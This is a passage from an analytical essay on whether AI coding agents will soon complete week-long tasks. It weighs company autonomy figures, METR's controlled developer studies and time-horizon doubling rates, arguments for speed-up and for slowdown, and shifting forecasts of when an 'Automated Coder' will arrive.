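Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

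That last figure measures autonomy, which is closer to what the forecast is about. It is compatible with Anthropic's 90%, since an agent can write every line of a change while an engineer decides what the change should do and corrects it twice. But it doesn't show how hard the other 12% of changes were. They could include week-long projects or be almost all small updates.

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a project requires more than writing its code, so this estimate is better evidence of harder work than Claude's share of lines of code. However, it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

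The share of projects Claude leads can also rise without Claude taking over any hard work from people. Suppose people lead 100 projects and Claude starts another 35 small ones that nobody would have had time for. Claude now leads 26% of the projects, although people still lead all the original ones. The extra projects may be valuable, but they would not be evidence that Claude can do harder work.

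OpenAI's internal estimates are the most useful of these company figures for judging difficulty because they separate assignments by length. The estimated success rate on assignments of four to eight hours was 35% in October. If that rate rises over the next year on similar assignments, the increase will be direct evidence for the forecast, unlike a higher share of AI-written code.

### Controlled studies of developers

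Unlike company figures, a controlled study can show what would have happened without the agents, because researchers choose at random whether a developer may use AI on each task.

The best-known result comes from early 2025, when METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. The tools were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the study is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

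METR reported a follow-up in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). For developers who had taken part in the first study, AI now appeared to reduce the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result is statistically significant.

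The true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so leaving them out lowers the estimate. Some developers also had several agents working at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to measure. METR concluded that it needed a different kind of study. The follow-up also used tools from late 2025, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about current agents.

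The time an agent saves doesn't show how difficult a task it can do. A developer could save half the time on every two-hour task with an agent that always fails on two-day tasks. An agent that can finish a two-day task might also save little time, if the developer then needs a day to understand and check the result.

To test the forecast, a study could have developers estimate the length of each task before it is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, then compare the benefit on short and long tasks. It would still miss projects that developers attempt only because they have an agent, since those can't be randomly assigned to be done without AI. These projects may include some of the hardest work that agents do.

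## Whether the improvement will continue

Agents still complete few of the long tasks that most resemble real work, so the forecast depends largely on how quickly they are improving. METR's time horizon is the longest record of that improvement.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

In March 2025, METR's data showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 task suite showed faster doubling in recent years. The table shows doubling times, with confidence intervals in brackets.

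| Period | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon becomes about seven times as long in a year if it doubles every 131 days (4.3 months), and 3.3 times as long if it doubles every seven months.

Some of the difference between the two suites' results comes from the tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose. This makes the measured trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

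Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect any single horizon. If the people METR timed were all twice as slow as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. An error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would be wrong if the percentage error grew with task length. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the longest tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be slower than the true growth.

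*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to another benchmark and finds a similar rate, with the horizon doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). But its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 38 hours, about three times METR's figure.

The growth before 2025 may have been easier to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and the best models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. But this can't explain the rise from one hour to 12 over the following year.

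### From 12 hours to a working week

If the horizon doubles every D months, growing from h hours to H hours takes

months needed = D × log₂(H/h)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. It would take 1.74 more doublings to reach a working week of 40 hours. The 80% horizon, starting from 1.5 hours, would take 4.74 doublings to reach the same length.

| Time to reach 40 hours | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 7 months |
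|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 7.5 months (October 2026) | 12 months (February 2027) |
| 80% horizon | 20 months (late 2027) | 33 months (late 2028) |

The 1.5-hour starting point is generous, since METR estimated only a little over one hour. Starting from METR's figure would add about two months at the faster rate.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date when agents can do a week's work by 13 months at the faster growth rate, because the 80% horizon starts at an eighth of the length of the 50% horizon and so needs three more doublings. Slower growth delays the 50% date by less than five months. Two people who agree about the trend could therefore still disagree by a year about the date, if one wants to delegate the work and the other only wants an even chance of success.

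The calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR describes the two trends as very similar, but they diverged for part of 2025. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the 80% horizon was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. By METR's first estimate, it was only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the 50% horizon had more than tripled since o3. It then rose to over an hour with Claude Opus 4.6. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon doubled about every six months, though the task suite changed in between. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours in mid-2028.

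METR's November results, in which Faisal says recent models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, fall between the 50% dates of October 2026 and February 2027. If the estimates are right, growth from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours in November is a doubling every 5.2 months. But the interval for the February estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon was 5.3 hours, it has since doubled about every three months, and if it was 66 hours, it hasn't grown at all. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's own staff urged people not to rely on the February figure, and concludes that the apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. The November figure also comes from a different task suite, so the comparison is a weak test of either growth rate.

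Estimates of the 80% horizon differ far more than the doubling times do. Naam uses Epoch AI's capabilities index to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026. Growth from 1.5 hours at the faster rate would have given about 4 hours by then. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon on real work of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

### Reasons to expect continued growth

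The most ambitious argument is that agents will speed up the research that produces better agents. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

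Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own progress in October.

A small experiment offers more direct evidence that newer models make researchers faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, which most research lacks.

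Speeding up researchers may not speed up progress by the same amount. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides AI progress into three steps: a better model supplies more research labour, this increases the total research effort, and that effort produces a better model. The second step could fail if experiments have to wait for computer chips. Suppose half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. Agents that wrote the code ten times as fast would make the project 1.8 times as fast, and writing it instantly would only double the project's speed. Davidson argues that a doubling with no sign of a bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

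Longer training tasks might also extend the trend. The argument is that agents get better at whatever developers train them on, and that developers have only begun to train them on work lasting many hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning on programming tasks would bring very fast progress in 2025, possibly an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps. Six months later the best measured horizon was 12 hours. The predicted growth may therefore have come later than expected, although we can't tell from the horizon alone how much of it came from training on longer tasks.

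Cotra suggests in her post on Planned Obsolescence that agents may not need to master very long tasks, because longer projects are easier to divide. Five engineers can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a team can build a shop's checkout and its stock system separately. If year-long projects are mostly collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

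She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The experiments in which agents had to build on their own earlier code give another reason for doubt, because the parts of a real project share code and an undetected fault in one can spoil the next.

The remaining argument is that verification is getting easier. Kleppmann expects AI to make formal verification routine, which would give developers a reliable reward for training on many more tasks. But somebody still has to write the specification, so easier proofs will help most with work whose goal people can already state precisely.

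### Reasons to expect a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, argues that reinforcement learning may have produced a burst of progress that companies can't repeat. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training, a company can increase that share's computing power tenfold by raising the total 9%. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times the total. The essay expects time horizons to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It also expects total computing power to grow more slowly after 2030, when keeping up the present rate would cost trillions of dollars.

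The same essay gives a good counterargument: the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in spending on computing power, because developers had found a more productive way to use that power, and they may find another. Even with a slowdown of this size, the 50% horizon would reach a working week by February 2027, later than forecast.

The horizon data show no slowdown yet. According to Newsroom America, METR found in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. However, METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data could imply completely different ceilings. Steady growth so far is therefore poor evidence about when growth will end.

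Ord emphasises the cost of using the models. *METR Time Horizons* reports his view that recent gains have come mainly from using more computing power on each task, and that developers can't keep increasing it for long. Long runs are especially expensive because the harness keeps resending the history. The 100-step run in the earlier example processed about 5.5 million input tokens, and a 1,000-step run would process about 505 million.

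Compaction removes most of that growth, and strong models seem to perform almost as well with it on the tasks tested so far. Newer models can also need less reasoning for the same work, as Kimi K3 did on easy coding tasks. An agent can also cost less than an engineer. The agent that rebuilt gotree cost $251 for work that would take a person at least two weeks. Cost is a more serious objection for projects that agents usually fail, because the user pays for the failures too.

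Training on long tasks multiplies these costs. Ten attempts at a problem like gotree would cost about $2,500 at the prices users pay, and if all ten failed, the usual training method couldn't use them to improve the model. Ten attempts at each of a thousand such problems would cost $2.5 million, which a leading AI company can easily afford. The delay may matter more than the cost, because each attempt takes 14 hours and can't be used for training until it ends.

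Good training tasks may be harder to obtain than money. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. People also have to build the verifiers. FrontierCode's tasks took over 40 hours each to build, and at that rate 10,000 tasks would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of one person's full-time work.

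Developers can avoid some of this labour by using existing standards. Any working program can supply the correct outputs for a task like those in MirrorCode, and agents can help to write new tasks and tests. This could give agents plenty of practice at rebuilding, translating and speeding up software, but it would give them much less at deciding what a customer needs. Performance on METR's task suite could therefore keep improving while performance on real assignments lags further behind.

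Agents may also need to learn on the job. METR compares them with people who are new to a project, and this choice matters more as tasks get longer. A newcomer might lose a day of a two-week task to unfamiliarity, but on a project that lasts years, engineers are useful in large part because they know about past decisions. *METR Time Horizons* lists continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after training, among the open problems where progress could speed up AI research.

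Cotra replies that agents are cheap and patient enough to document a project far more thoroughly than any human team would. Agents in the compaction experiments often failed to look up their earlier decisions, but developers can probably train models to search their notes better. Nobody has shown that notes can replace years of experience with a codebase.

### How earlier forecasts have done

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The older trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case the recent acceleration was real.

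Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She distrusted METR's exact figure, but noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

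The November results suggest that she was right to abandon 24 hours. They are close to the top of her original range, but well short of 100 hours. Growing from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December would require doubling about every 3.4 months, while doubling every 4.3 months would give 63 hours. The November figure is too rough to rule out 100 hours.

Forecasts that expected faster growth have done worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a rapid path to superhuman AI. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75%. A commenter on tdo's thread noted when GPT-5 came out that the scenario's curve for the 80% horizon reached 4 hours at the end of 2025. Two months into 2026, Claude Opus 4.6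 was at only a little over one hour.

The commenter correctly doubted that any model that year would come close to the 4 hours, but also thought GPT-5 would probably be the year's biggest release. By the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon more than twice as long as GPT-5's, according to METR's first estimate.

### Forecasts of tasks and forecasts of jobs

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A prediction that agents will finish 40-hour tasks is not enough to date that point with any certainty. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the April figures and the ones they replaced, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August figures.

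| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Within eight months, both forecasters moved their median dates about two years earlier. Lifland's range in August was also extremely wide, with a 10% chance of the event coming before June 2027 and a 10% chance of it coming after October 2070.

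Converting task length into jobs takes a lot of guesswork. Kokotajlo originally thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, then reduced this to one year (about 2,000 working hours) because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and keeps doubling every 4.3 months, it will reach one year in late 2029, more than a year after his April median forecast. It would get there sooner only if the doubling time shortened. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that people strongly disagree about whether this will happen, and that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

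They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's version, AI doubled programmers' speed in August 2026, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The starting value is uncertain too. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April, while METR's controlled study found at most 1.2, which METR considers too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

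In November the group became much more confident that the change is close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

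METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them more than any other evidence. They calculate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this was less than 4%. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on a report whose best evidence is secret. It also depends on gains in research skill carrying over to every kind of office work, and Epoch AI's November tests offer little support for that.

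Naam takes the opposite view. He finds that agents' horizons on actual work are much shorter, and argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than popular extrapolations predict. Even if growth continues, the dates could move a long way. Going from a 12-minute horizon to a 40-hour one takes 7.6 doublings, which would take until about mid-2029 at one doubling every 4.3 months, or until early 2031 at one every seven months.

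Four months of data from one company are a weak basis for a growth rate, and Naam discusses the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI and Google. He also considers the objection that some assignments are impossible. This could have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If nobody could complete 15% of the assignments, perhaps because a needed file doesn't exist, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent could reach 80%.
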